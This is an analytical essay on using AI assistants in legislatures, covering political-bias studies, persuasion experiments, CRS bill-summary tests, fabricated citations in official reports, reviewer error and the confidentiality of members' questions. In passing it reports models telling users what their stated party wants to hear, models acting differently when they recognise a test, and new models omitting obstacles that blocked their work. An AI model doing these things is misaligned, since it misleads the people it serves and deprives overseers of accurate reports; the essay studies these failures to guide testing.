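In June 2026 The Washington Post reused the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall but limited each answer to 30 words. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's model contained only left-leaning arguments. Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time, even on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 presented both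 sides in 57% of its answers and only the left's in the other 43%. OpenAI could not reproduce the results, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test with different results. Before Sweden's election in September 2026, six models wrote in Swedish about 107 policy proposals. Each model was given 77 writing tasks per proposal, from policy briefs to social media captions, and each task was worded neutrally, favourably and unfavourably, for a total of 148,302 requests. This time OpenAI's model was the most balanced. At least half of its answers to the neutral wording were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with nine proposals for Grok.

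The two tests used different questions, countries and scoring, so several things could explain the gap. Answer length probably explains much of it, since a model limited to 30 words may have to pick a side. If so, an assistant's shortest answers need the most checking. Aides are also more likely to paste a short answer straight into a briefing.

The Swedish test also has weaknesses. Its example of a "neutral" request asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites a supportive answer. In the neutral condition, no model mostly opposed any proposal. The researchers also used a Gemini model to classify the answers and had not finished checking its classifications against those of human readers.

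The Social Democrats, the main centre-left party, were closest to all six models, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically significant. The scoring also makes closeness hard to interpret. Parties could score 1 or 2 points for or against a proposal but never 0, so a perfectly neutral model, with 0 on every proposal, would be closest to whichever party held the mildest positions.

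Models may also respond differently depending on which politician a text names. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, inserted the names of people, countries and companies into otherwise controlled texts and found that models consistently favoured left-wing politicians over right-wing ones. This matters for an AI assistant used in lawmaking because much of what it reads carries a politician's name. An easy precaution is to swap the sponsors' names on a few bills and see whether the summaries change.

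### How an average can hide a slant

Overall, Grok's answers in the Swedish test were about equally close to the Social Democrats and to the Moderates, the main centre-right party. But its answers strongly favoured making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, scoring 1.2 on a scale from −2 to 2, while the other models averaged about 0. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a score near zero can come from neutral answers or from opposite slants that cancel out.

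In a hypothetical paired-prompt test, a legislature gives an assistant 200 pairs of requests, 40 on each of five topics. Each pair has one right-leaning request and one left-leaning request. Reviewers from both parties score every answer from 0 to 10, with 0 for a refusal. The gap is the score for the right-leaning request minus the score for the left-leaning one.

| Topic | Average gap | Refused only the right-leaning request | Refused only the left-leaning request |
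|---|---|---|---|
| Gun laws | −2.0 | 6 | 0 |
| Immigration | −1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Health care | +0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Energy | +1.6 | 1 | 5 |
| Taxes | +1.8 | 0 | 5 |

The assistant gives conservatives much worse help than progressives on gun laws, and progressives much worse help than conservatives on taxes. Gaps in opposite directions nearly cancel out, so the average over all 200 pairs is only 0.02 points. The assistant also refused each side 12 times, so it looks balanced on both measures. Ignoring the plus and minus signs gives an average gap of 1.42 points, which shows the unequal treatment much more clearly.

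Some of these gaps could be due to chance. If the gaps within each topic have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of 40 pairs has a standard error of 3/√40, or about 0.47. Chance alone would rarely produce a topic average more than two standard errors (about 0.95 points) from zero, so the assistant passes on health care and fails on the other four topics. Even a fair assistant would fail at least one of five topics about a fifth of the time, so the testers should rerun any failed topic with fresh requests.

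Anthropic's 1,350 pairs average nine per topic. With the same spread, nine pairs would leave a margin of error of 2 points either way, enough to hide nearly every gap in the table. Anthropic's score does avoid the cancelling problem, because an uneven pair lowers it whichever side got the worse answer, but for the same reason it doesn't show which side that was.

### Does a slanted assistant change minds?

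In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Jillian Fisher, Feng and colleagues asked 299 Americans to play a mayor dividing city money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Participants showed a first draft to a chatbot, discussed it and then made a final decision. The researchers had secretly made some chatbots liberal and others conservative. Democrats who talked to a conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7% and raised veterans' services by 5.5%. Republicans who talked to a liberal one cut public safety by 6.6% and raised education by 5.0%. Participants who recognised that their chatbot was slanted were still swayed by it.

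*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found a far smaller effect in ordinary use. For eight weeks, some of the study's 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. These participants' attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

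The effect of open persuasion mostly fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI model immediately moved opinions by 12.9 points, but only 1.9 points remained when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026.

These results are compatible if the effect depends on how directly people discuss the question with the model and how soon afterwards they decide. The would-be mayors had to exchange at least three messages with the chatbot about the budget they were about to set. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot could discuss the subject only when it came up.

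None of these experiments tested legislative staff. An aide who has covered tax policy for ten years is presumably harder to sway than a member of the public, and she has colleagues, lobbyists and a boss with settled views to argue with her. But junior aides often get subjects they know nothing about. The budget researchers also had people form opinions on obscure subjects such as the Lacey Act of 1900, and about 80% of their first questions were about what the subject was. An aide with an unfamiliar bill would probably start the same way.

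An aide's work also resembles the budget task more than the eight-week experiment. She discusses her subject with the assistant constantly, and her memo may go to the member the same afternoon, before any effect has had time to fade. The slant can matter even if the aide doesn't change her mind. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) found that a slanted writing assistant affected what people wrote as well as what they thought, and the member reads what the aide writes.

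### When the assistant knows the member's party

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Training probably encourages it, because developers reward answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

To measure political sycophancy, Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models the 500 Pew questions with the largest partisan gaps, changing only what the user said about himself. When the user didn't introduce himself, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when he claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when he claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

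The shift to the right was much larger than the shift to the left, partly because the models had less room to move left. Törnberg and Schimmel think the models also assumed from the start that the user leaned left. When asked what the unidentified user wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. When asked who that user probably was, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses, often because of the multiple-choice format.

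A model that recognises a test may behave differently when an aide uses it, and a score from an obvious questionnaire may partly reflect how the model treats academics. A legislature should make its test requests look like real office work, including typos, and send them through the accounts that staff use. It should also vary the tone of the requests, since OpenAI found that heated wording had an effect of its own.

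The Pew questions were mostly about opinions, so the experiment doesn't prove that a model would give Republicans different facts. But a model can mislead two offices without saying anything false. Suppose official forecasters predict that a minimum wage bill would eliminate 100,000 jobs and lift 150,000 people out of poverty (both numbers are invented). When a Republican office and a Democratic office each ask what the bill would do, the model tells the first only about the job losses and the second only about the fall in poverty. Both answers are true, but at the markup each member will think the other is hiding something.

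Keeping the member's party out of the prompt helps only a little. An assistant that can read the office's files will quickly find speeches and press releases that reveal it, and an ordinary conversation reveals it after a few questions. Bruinsma's team did not test the effect of conversation history, which Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes as a next step for the research.

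The better protection is to limit how the assistant uses information about a member. It can use her district to find local figures and her stated goal to judge which options serve it, but it should not use her party to choose facts. Testers can check this by asking the same question with no introduction, then as a Democrat, then as a Republican, and comparing the factual claims line by line.

### May an assistant write a one-sided brief?

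An AI model should be able to write one-sided briefs for either side, because legislators spend much of their time arguing for things. Each brief argues for a single position because the requester asked for it, and carries a label saying so. The Congressional Research Service already does something similar for both supporters and opponents of a bill. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms their supporters would recognise, and OpenAI doesn't count one-sided coverage as bias if the user requested it.

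Equal willingness is the easiest part to test. In the Swedish study, the models argued against a proposal 97–99% of the time when asked, but for one only 83–93% of the time. The proposals came from both left and right, so the gap isn't a party slant. It would still be unfair in a legislature, because a bill's sponsor would get a hedged brief more often than its opponents would.

Quality is harder to equalise, because a fluent brief can be wrong. In the experiment reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, AI models argued for candidates in three countries, and in all three the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. A paired-prompt test that graded only depth and tone could give both sets of arguments the top score. A conservative member would then enter a debate with more errors in her notes than her opponent,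 which is worse for her than if the assistant had refused to help.

One remedy is to have the assistant compile the facts before it knows which side it will argue. Both briefs then draw only on that list, which should include facts inconvenient to each side. There is some evidence that requiring accuracy works. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could talk people into conspiracy theories about as well as out of them. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them far worse at promoting the theories.

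That remedy will be weaker in ordinary politics, because a conspiracy theory has few true facts to support it, while both sides of a tax debate have plenty. So the assistant also needs a rule about omissions. It may leave an inconvenient fact out of a brief, but it may not make a claim that the missing fact would overturn. In a brief for a higher top tax rate, for example, it can cite Hungerford's CRS study but can't present it as proof that higher rates do no harm.

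An assistant that gives opposing offices the same facts and the same effort may still write a weaker brief for one of them because that side has less evidence. It should leave the brief that way and privately warn the office about the objections it will face.

The label should say whose side the brief takes and that it does so on request, because readers use that information. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its influence on all 60 British policy issues tested. The label should be on the document itself, since an aide may forward it to someone who never saw the request. A speech delivered by the member doesn't need a label, because listeners know that a speech argues for something.

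### The argument that neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Jillian Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model can be fully neutral. The midpoint between left and right is a political position, and declining to take a position favours whichever side is already stronger. Even tolerance of opposing views is a value that some people reject. Neutrality is also technically difficult, because people with opinions write the training data and rate the answers, and because a model that is neutral on average can still slant a particular reply.

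Most of this is right, and a similar problem arises in legislatures. An assistant that treats the two largest parties identically may still ignore a small party, or a position that neither large party holds. And one that presumes current law is sound unless shown otherwise helps whoever benefits from that law.

But some assistants can still be less slanted than others. Fisher, Appel and their colleagues draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. An assistant can refuse to answer, answer a safer, related question, present every reasonable view or label its own slant. A developer can give all users the same answer, give each user a model that shares their politics or publish the model's known biases. A society can keep several different models in use.

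Some of these approaches suit a legislature much better than others. Refusing to answer is easy to do evenly, but it leaves the member without an answer. Presenting every reasonable view works better for choices between values than for questions of fact. Giving each party a model that shares its politics would be the worst choice for research, because it would deliberately make the model sycophantic. House staff can choose among four approved chatbots, but asking a second one may only repeat the first one's slant. In the Post's test, the models behind ChatGPT and Claude both gave one-sided answers that leaned left.

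Giving every user the same facts is the most useful of the eight, and the easiest to audit. But the impossibility argument also applies to whoever writes the test requests. If one party's staff wrote both halves of each pair, the other side's request might well be a caricature. Each party should therefore write its own half and grade the brief the assistant writes in response, since its staff know best what a good argument for their side sounds like. If the parties can't agree that a pair of requests matches, the testers can report its results separately.

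## How accurate and well sourced must an answer be?

An aide should be able to repeat any claim in an AI assistant's answer without embarrassing the member she works for. No model or analyst meets that standard every time, so the assistant also has to make its claims easy to check. The best-known evidence on accuracy is a poor guide to what current models can do. Staff at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) rejected more than 97% of the bill summaries that AI models wrote for them. FedScoop reported that lawmakers were "stunned" when they heard this in June 2026.

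### The CRS test of bill summaries

Twelve people at CRS write the bill summaries that appear on Congress.gov. Members had introduced more than 14,000 bills in the current Congress by May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform*. The Library of Congress' *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026) lists 5,407 summaries published in fiscal 2025. That is about 450 per person, or nearly two every working day, and thousands of bills still get their summaries late or not at all.

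In March 2024 Robert Newlen, then the interim director of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), told a House subcommittee that CRS was developing five AI models to help summarize bills, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024). He was already wary of AI summaries. Politico had announced AI-written bill summaries for its subscribers that January, and FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries* reported that the examples CRS checked "did not pass the test".

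CRS ran its own test with LC Labs, a group at the Library of Congress, using six models to summarise about 1,000 bills. CRS staff judged the summaries on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, and found fewer than 3% good enough to publish. Newlen (2026), in *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, told senators there were 3,000 summaries, so fewer than 90 passed. Six models summarising every bill would have produced about 6,000, so each model was presumably given only some of the bills.

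Accounts differ on the dates of the testing. FedScoop reported that it took two years. First Branch Forecast reported that the models had come out over the last two years, and that the written testimony of Karen Donfried, the CRS director, placed the testing in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. If the written testimony is right, every model tested was more than two years old by December 2026.

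Donfried told the committee that a bill summary is harder to write than it looks, because it has to explain how the bill would change the law. A bill may do nothing but replace one year in a statute with another. Nobody can tell from the bill alone which programme that extends, so a model without the statute would have to guess.

### What the 3% figure leaves open

CRS has released very little about its method. First Branch Forecast learned from the hearing that the testers had used free versions of popular products, but not much else. CRS does not appear to have published the models' names, the prompts, the graders' instructions or the criterion that most summaries failed. It also does not appear to have said whether the models were given the existing law.

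The average may also hide large differences between models. At a budget hearing, Newlen described the results as "some models successful, some not", according to Legis1's *Library of Congress Budget Hearing Spotlights Cybersecurity Gaps, AI Ambitions*. If each of the six models wrote 500 summaries and one model wrote all of the roughly 90 that passed, that model's success rate would be 18%, which is still bad but six times the average.

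CRS also did not report how its own staff's first drafts would have scored. Because CRS reviews its analysts' work before publishing it, a fair comparison would have the same graders score unedited human and AI drafts without knowing which were which.

Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, ran a similar test in early 2024. It had staff and the AI model Llama 2 separately summarise the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers who didn't know that AI was involved gave the human summaries 81% of the available points and the AI summaries 47%. Five documents is a tiny sample, and Llama 2 was not a leading model even then. But the human score is useful because it shows that graders find plenty wrong with human work too.

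A legislature deciding whether to use a model in December 2026 can't rely on a test from 2024, because AI models have since gone from struggling with long documents to finishing software projects that take a skilled person more than a day. CRS could rerun the same bills through current models, with the relevant statutes attached, for very little money. Until someone does, it will be unclear whether current models can summarise bills.

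### The arithmetic of strict standards

A summary had to meet all four of CRS's criteria, which can make the overall pass rate much lower than the rate for any one criterion. If a model met each criterion 42% of the time, and the criteria were independent, only about 3% of its summaries (0.42⁴) would meet all four.

The criteria are surely not independent, since a garbled summary is probably inaccurate as well. If every rejected summary failed on all four, the pass rate for each criterion would be 3%. If each failed on only one, with the failures split evenly, the pass rate for each would be about 76%. A model with the second pattern might be a decent assistant to an editor, while one with the first would be useless. CRS could show which kind it has by publishing the pass rate for each criterion as well as the combined rate.

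The same arithmetic applies to the claims within an answer. If each claim in a memo has a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent, then 0.98²⁰ or about 67% of 20-claim memos contain no error:

| Chance that each claim is right | 5 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 78% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

If errors were independent, the assistant would have to get about 99.7% of its claims right for 95% of its 20-claim memos to be free of errors. But errors tend to cluster, because a model that misreads one definition will get several claims wrong at once. For the same overall accuracy, clustering leaves more memos free of errors but puts more errors in each of the rest.

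Under a single accuracy target, a wrong page number counts as much as a wrong deadline, so it makes more sense to set a separate limit for each kind of error. The limit for invented sources can be zero, because software can look up every citation before the aide sees the answer. Nobody can promise that an assistant will never misread a tax statute, since experienced lawyers misread them too. A legislature should measure the rate of misreadings, publish it and decide which uses it is good enough for. More errors are acceptable in a first look at a bill the member would otherwise ignore than in a summary on Congress.gov.

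### What CRS did next

After the test, CRS stopped trying to get a finished summary from a model and looked for smaller jobs within the process, Donfried told the Committee on House Administration. She thought AI could do well at one early step, identifying which bills are heading to the floor so that analysts can summarise those first. CRS has a plan for seven such uses. It expects current staff to be able to produce significantly more summaries, though it has given no figure in public.

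This is a sensible response to a bad result. A wrong guess about the floor schedule wastes some of an analyst's time, while a wrong summary may mislead everyone who reads it. But the response does not address the main question, because most of the work is presumably writing the summary rather than finding the right bill.

CRS's request for $1.6 million and five staff is part of a $5.446 million request for an AI platform, according to the Library's budget justification. Most of the rest, $3.351 million, would go to the Library's technology office. The platform would let the Library train a model on legislative data under its own control, which Donfried said might eventually make AI-written summaries possible.

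Newlen warned senators that without money in fiscal 2027 the plan would "very likely become obsolete" because AI is changing so fast. He may well be right, but a plan that goes out of date within a year is a risky basis for a platform. The most durable thing CRS could buy is a good set of test bills, with summaries its own analysts have approved, that it keeps private and runs through each new model.

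According to Legis1, CRS expects its fiscal 2027 comparison of five chatbots to take 12 months, so results are unlikely before late 2027. By then, the developers will probably have replaced every model in the comparison. A test that CRS can repeat in a week would be more useful.

Funding was still uncertain in the summer. The House Appropriations Committee approved its legislative branch bill 34 to 28 in May, but neither chamber had passed one by 30 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). The committee's bill would give the Library $875 million, $23 million more than in fiscal 2026 but about $8 million less than it requested, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats. That gap is larger than the whole AI request, so the total doesn't show whether the platform would be funded. Donfried suggested that CRS might use leftover money at the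 end of the year for parts of the plan.

### Tests of legal research, summaries and citations

*Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval on about 200 questions. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions, Westlaw's tool on about 33%, and GPT-4 without retrieval on 43%. Retrieval clearly helped, but not enough to justify some suppliers' claims that their products were free of hallucinations.

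The second half of that definition is important for legislatures. An aide can easily expose an invented case because a search finds nothing, but has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the claim.

Models had improved by the time the testing company Vals AI published its legal research report in October 2025. The report compared four AI products, including ChatGPT, with lawyers who answered the same questions without AI. The products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers averaged 69%. CRS's test had no such comparison with humans. A legislature that insists on human research because AI makes mistakes should find out how many mistakes its own researchers make. Aides still need to check AI answers, since all four products fell more than 20 points short of a perfect score.

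Results on current affairs were worse. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, were more common (31%) than major accuracy problems, including outdated information (20%). All four suppliers are on CRS's list for its 2027 comparison.

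Summaries can also mislead by dropping qualifications. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific papers from ten models. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to state a finding more broadly than the paper did. "The drug helped patients in this trial" might become "the drug helps patients". Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. In a legislature, the same kind of error would be describing a pilot scheme in three states as a national programme.

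These studies used different questions and definitions, so comparing their percentages doesn't give a valid ranking of the tools. Companies have also replaced most of these models with much better ones. The kinds of error will probably last longer than the error rates. Unsupported citations, old versions and lost qualifications all persisted through 2025.

### Invented references in official documents

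Official reports have cited works that don't exist. In May 2025 a US commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The news site NOTUS checked the report's more than 500 citations and found that seven of the cited studies did not exist. One citation listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a paper on teenagers' anxiety, but she told reporters she hadn't written it. Other researchers complained that the report misdescribed their papers. The Washington Post found that some of the report's web links contained traces of a marker that OpenAI's software adds to citations.

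The White House blamed "formatting issues" and released a corrected version. Officials insisted the substance hadn't changed. But for several days, coverage of the report focused on its footnotes, even for the parts backed by good evidence.

Deloitte made a similar mistake in Australia. The employment department paid the firm about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the review in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works his colleagues had never written. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model and cut the reference list from 141 entries to 127. The firm also agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

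The department said that removing the 14 references did not affect the recommendations. If so, the recommendations can't have depended on them. Other long reference lists may also include sources that the answer doesn't depend on. An answer with five sources that someone has read is better than one with twenty unread sources, which an assistant can add in a second.

In Canada, a 418-page education plan for Newfoundland and Labrador contained at least 15 references that CBC journalists could not trace. One was to a film called *Schoolyard Games*, and it matched a made-up example in a university's citation guide. Nobody has proved that AI produced the references, but the film shows why searching for a title isn't a sufficient check. A search would have found the title on a genuine university website, and only someone who looked for the film itself would have learned that it didn't exist.

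### Five sourcing rules

Each of these failures suggests a rule.

**Each claim should cite a specific passage in a primary document.** A claim about a bill should cite the bill's text, with the section number and a link that opens at the cited passage. A news report about the bill is a poor substitute. This has been technically possible for years. *Simplifying Capitol Hill*, from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a prototype that students there built in 2023, which answered questions about a bill and linked each answer to the source text. One footnote at the end of a paragraph with six claims isn't enough, because the reader can't tell which claim it supports.

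**An assistant should give the version of a bill it read and the date it checked for a newer one.** The text of a bill in Congress changes as the bill moves from introduction through committee to the floor. Members also fold bills into other bills. When that happens, the original "essentially disappears from the user" on Congress.gov, according to First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By*. An assistant that finds only the original may correctly describe a bill that is no longer active and miss the bill that now includes it.

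An assistant should mark which sentences quote the source and which are its own inferences. Software can check a quotation against the source letter by letter, which would have caught the invented judgment in Deloitte's review, but a person has to check an inference. Marking the two lets the reviewer spend her time on the inferences.

**An assistant should disclose when a source has an interest in the claim it makes.** Newlen's warning about obsolescence, for example, comes from the head of the agency that would receive the money. The warning may be true, and an assistant should report it, but the reader needs to know who made it. The same goes for a utility-funded study of data centres. The assistant should look for the funder as well as the author, because an industry grant may have paid for an academic's study.

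**An assistant should report what it looked for and did not find.** For example, it could write "No estimate from the Congressional Budget Office was available on 4 December." If it says nothing, the member can't tell whether it found no estimate, failed to open it or never looked. Developers can't assume that newer models will handle this better by themselves. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent.

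So a legislature should put the instruction in writing and test whether the model follows it. The legislature should also have the retrieval software keep its own list of searches and failed downloads and print it under the answer, so that readers don't have to rely on the model to report a missing document.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

Suppose a law says that the Secretary "may make grants to counties" for flood warning systems, covering up to 50% of the cost, until 30 September 2027. A bill to amend it adds tribes to the eligible recipients, raises the limit to 75%, extends the deadline to 30 September 2031, and authorises $40 million a year for fiscal years 2028 to 2031. In June the committee reports a new version that sets the limit at 65% instead of 75% and requires recipients to publish their flood data within 24 hours.

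An aide asks for a summary in July and gets this:

> The bill requires the Secretary to make flood warning grants to counties and tribes. It raises the maximum federal share from 50% to 75%, extends the programme by four years and provides $160 million.

It reads well. A reviewer with the law and both versions of the bill would find the following:

| Claim | What the documents say | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
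| The Secretary must make grants | The law says "may", and the bill leaves that word alone | Wrong |
| Counties and tribes are eligible | The bill adds tribes to the law's "counties" | Right |
| The maximum share rises to 75% | True of the introduced version; the committee's version says 65% | Out of date |
| The programme continues for four more years | The law's end date moves from 2027 to 2031 | Right, by inference from two documents |
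| The bill provides $160 million | It authorises 4 × $40 million, and a later appropriations law would have to provide it | Right sum, wrong verb |

Two of the five claims are right. The summary also leaves out the duty to publish data, and checking the claims one at a time would not reveal that omission. The reviewer also has to go through the bill and check whether each provision is in the summary or is too minor to include.

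The repaired version is about the same length:

> The bill, as reported in June, would let the Secretary make flood warning grants to tribes as well as counties (section 2). It would raise the maximum federal share from 50% to 65%, extend the programme from 2027 to 2031 and authorise $40 million a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate. Recipients would have to publish flood data within 24 hours (section 4).

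CRS would have been right to reject the original, and a test like the one in 2024 would have counted it as a complete failure. Yet an analyst with the documents open could fix it in perhaps ten minutes, while writing a summary from scratch might take an hour. The percentage of acceptable summaries doesn't measure that difference, so CRS should also time its analysts as they correct AI drafts and as they write their own. If correcting takes longer, the drafts aren't worth using, however good they sound.

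Software could have caught some of these errors. It can compare the two versions and flag the changed percentage, and it can check that a summary uses "requires" only where the provision contains "shall" or "must". It would have trouble judging whether the data rule is important enough to mention.

### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Most legislatures rely on a person to catch the model's errors. The evidence on how well people do this is discouraging, though most of it comes from other kinds of work.

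Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem that was visible on the instruments, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

Experts do better than novices when an AI system is wrong, but they still often err. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. A senior tax analyst checking an AI memo is probably more like the very experienced radiologists, and a new aide with an unfamiliar bill is more like the least experienced.

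Better models may make reviewing harder, because errors become rarer. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, because they had learned to give up quickly. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last fifty memos may likewise give up too quickly on the next one.

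None of these experiments involved legislative staff reading text against a deadline. A deadline presumably makes things worse, partly because people skip the review altogether. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, explained to Senator Chuck Grassley how their courts had issued orders containing AI errors. An intern had used ChatGPT for one order, and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the other. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before their usual review.

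Review also takes up the time of the people who are best at the work. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) argues that when expert staff check AI-drafted bills for errors, they have less time to improve the policy. The claim isn't based on measurement, but it is consistent with the workload at CRS, where twelve people already write nearly two summaries each a day. An assistant that doubled the number of drafts without making them easier to check could leave CRS further behind.

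To address this, a legislature can have software check that sources exist and quotations match, so that people only have to judge meaning. It can ask reviewers to record the passage that supports each important claim, which is much harder to do without thinking than ticking a box marked "reviewed". It can also plant a few known errors in drafts, as airport security does with images of weapons, to measure how many the reviewers find. If they find 70%, managers can expect about three errors to remain in an AI draft that started with ten. Managers must also remove any planted errors that the reviewers missed.

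When there isn't time for any of this, the assistant should make fewer claims. If each claim has a 98% chance of being correct, a 20-claim memo has about a one-in-three chance of containing an error, compared with one in ten for a five-claim answer. An aide can also open five sources in the 15 minutes before a markup.

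## Who may see what a lawmaker asks?

Only the office that asks an AI assistant a question should see that question, unless the office chooses to share it. Legislative research services already work this way, because a question can reveal a member's plan before she is ready to announce it. If a senator asks how a committee could subpoena a drug company's trial results, a leak would warn the company that an investigation may be coming. A member who asks for the best evidence against her own bill may have doubts or may only be preparing for a debate, but opponents who learned of the question would probably say she had doubts. The Federation of American Scientists argued that confidentiality lets offices consider "politically sensitive or unpopular topics" without committing themselves too early.

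### The promise and its legal basis

In September 2015 the Congressional Research Service (CRS) gave its staff detailed rules on keeping members' questions secret. Government Executive's *Leaked CRS Memo Rekindles Debate on Protecting Lawmaker Confidentiality* (2015) reports that one aim was to let members pursue controversial research without fear of political attack. Staff may never tell another office, a government official or the press what they have done for a particular member. Even if the member publishes a CRS memo, staff may not give copies to other offices. They must write a new memo instead, and they may neither confirm nor deny that CRS wrote the first one.

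The Federation of American Scientists called this overkill. It is right about the copies, since rewriting an analysis that anyone can download wastes an analyst's time. The case for refusing to confirm who wrote a memo is better, because if analysts denied writing the fakes, their silence about a leaked memo would show that it was genuine.

The legal basis for this confidentiality is patchy. The 1970 act that created the Congressional Research Service (CRS) in its present form has no confidentiality clause, and CRS's main statute in the U.S. Code did not mention confidential products until a 2018 amendment. Before then, CRS relied on a spending restriction, a Senate resolution and the Constitution, as it explained in *Congressional Policy Concerning the Distribution of CRS Written Products to the Public* (1999).

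The spending restriction dates from fiscal 1952 and stopped CRS from publishing its work without a congressional committee's approval. The Senate passed its resolution in March 1980, after a judge at the Federal Trade Commission issued a "sweeping subpoena" on behalf of oil companies for CRS documents about their industry. The Senate sent its own lawyers to represent CRS and resolved that CRS's communications with members and committees are "under the custody and control of the Congress". Senator Robert Byrd, who introduced the resolution, reasoned that CRS does the same work for members as their own staff does.

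The constitutional protection is the Speech or Debate Clause, which bars questioning members "in any other Place" about speech or debate in Congress. It covers "legislative acts" as well as speeches, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause*, and its main purpose is to keep the executive and the courts out of legislative work. It can also shield documents from forced disclosure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Did CIA Violate the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause?* reports a CRS finding that the CIA may have violated the clause by searching computers used by the Senate Intelligence Committee.

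But the Supreme Court held in 1972 that the clause doesn't protect a member's political activities, and it has since treated informing the public as unprotected too. A question about amending a bill therefore has much stronger protection than a request for a newsletter about the same bill. An aide may well ask an assistant for both in one conversation, and a court would then have to separate the protected parts from the rest.

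### Public reports and private memos

People who argue about secrecy at CRS often don't distinguish among the identity of the person who asked, the memo written for that person, and the general report written for all of Congress. Publishing a general report on farm subsidies doesn't reveal which members are worried about them. A memo could reveal who asked for it, even without a name on it, because the way it frames the problem may point to one office.

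CRS managers nevertheless opposed publishing even the general reports. The 1999 paper warned that lobbyists would pressure analysts, that analysts would start writing for academics, and that members would make more confidential requests to get time to think. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Daniel Mulhollan, then CRS's director, later added that courts might stop seeing CRS as part of Congress's staff if it spoke directly to the public. That would put the constitutional protection of its confidential work at risk.

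In October 2015, a group of former CRS employees with more than 500 years of combined service wrote to the responsible committees in favour of publishing CRS reports, which they considered non-confidential. In the letter, reproduced by beSpacific, they distinguished the reports from CRS memos, which they wanted to keep secret.

Congress adopted that distinction in March 2018. Under the U.S. Code's *Equal access to Congressional Research Service Reports* (2021), the Library of Congress must post the reports that CRS makes available to all of Congress. The posted reports must be free, searchable and available for bulk download, though CRS may remove its analysts' names. Work that CRS prepares for a confidential request stays private, and only Congress and its members, offices and committees may release it.

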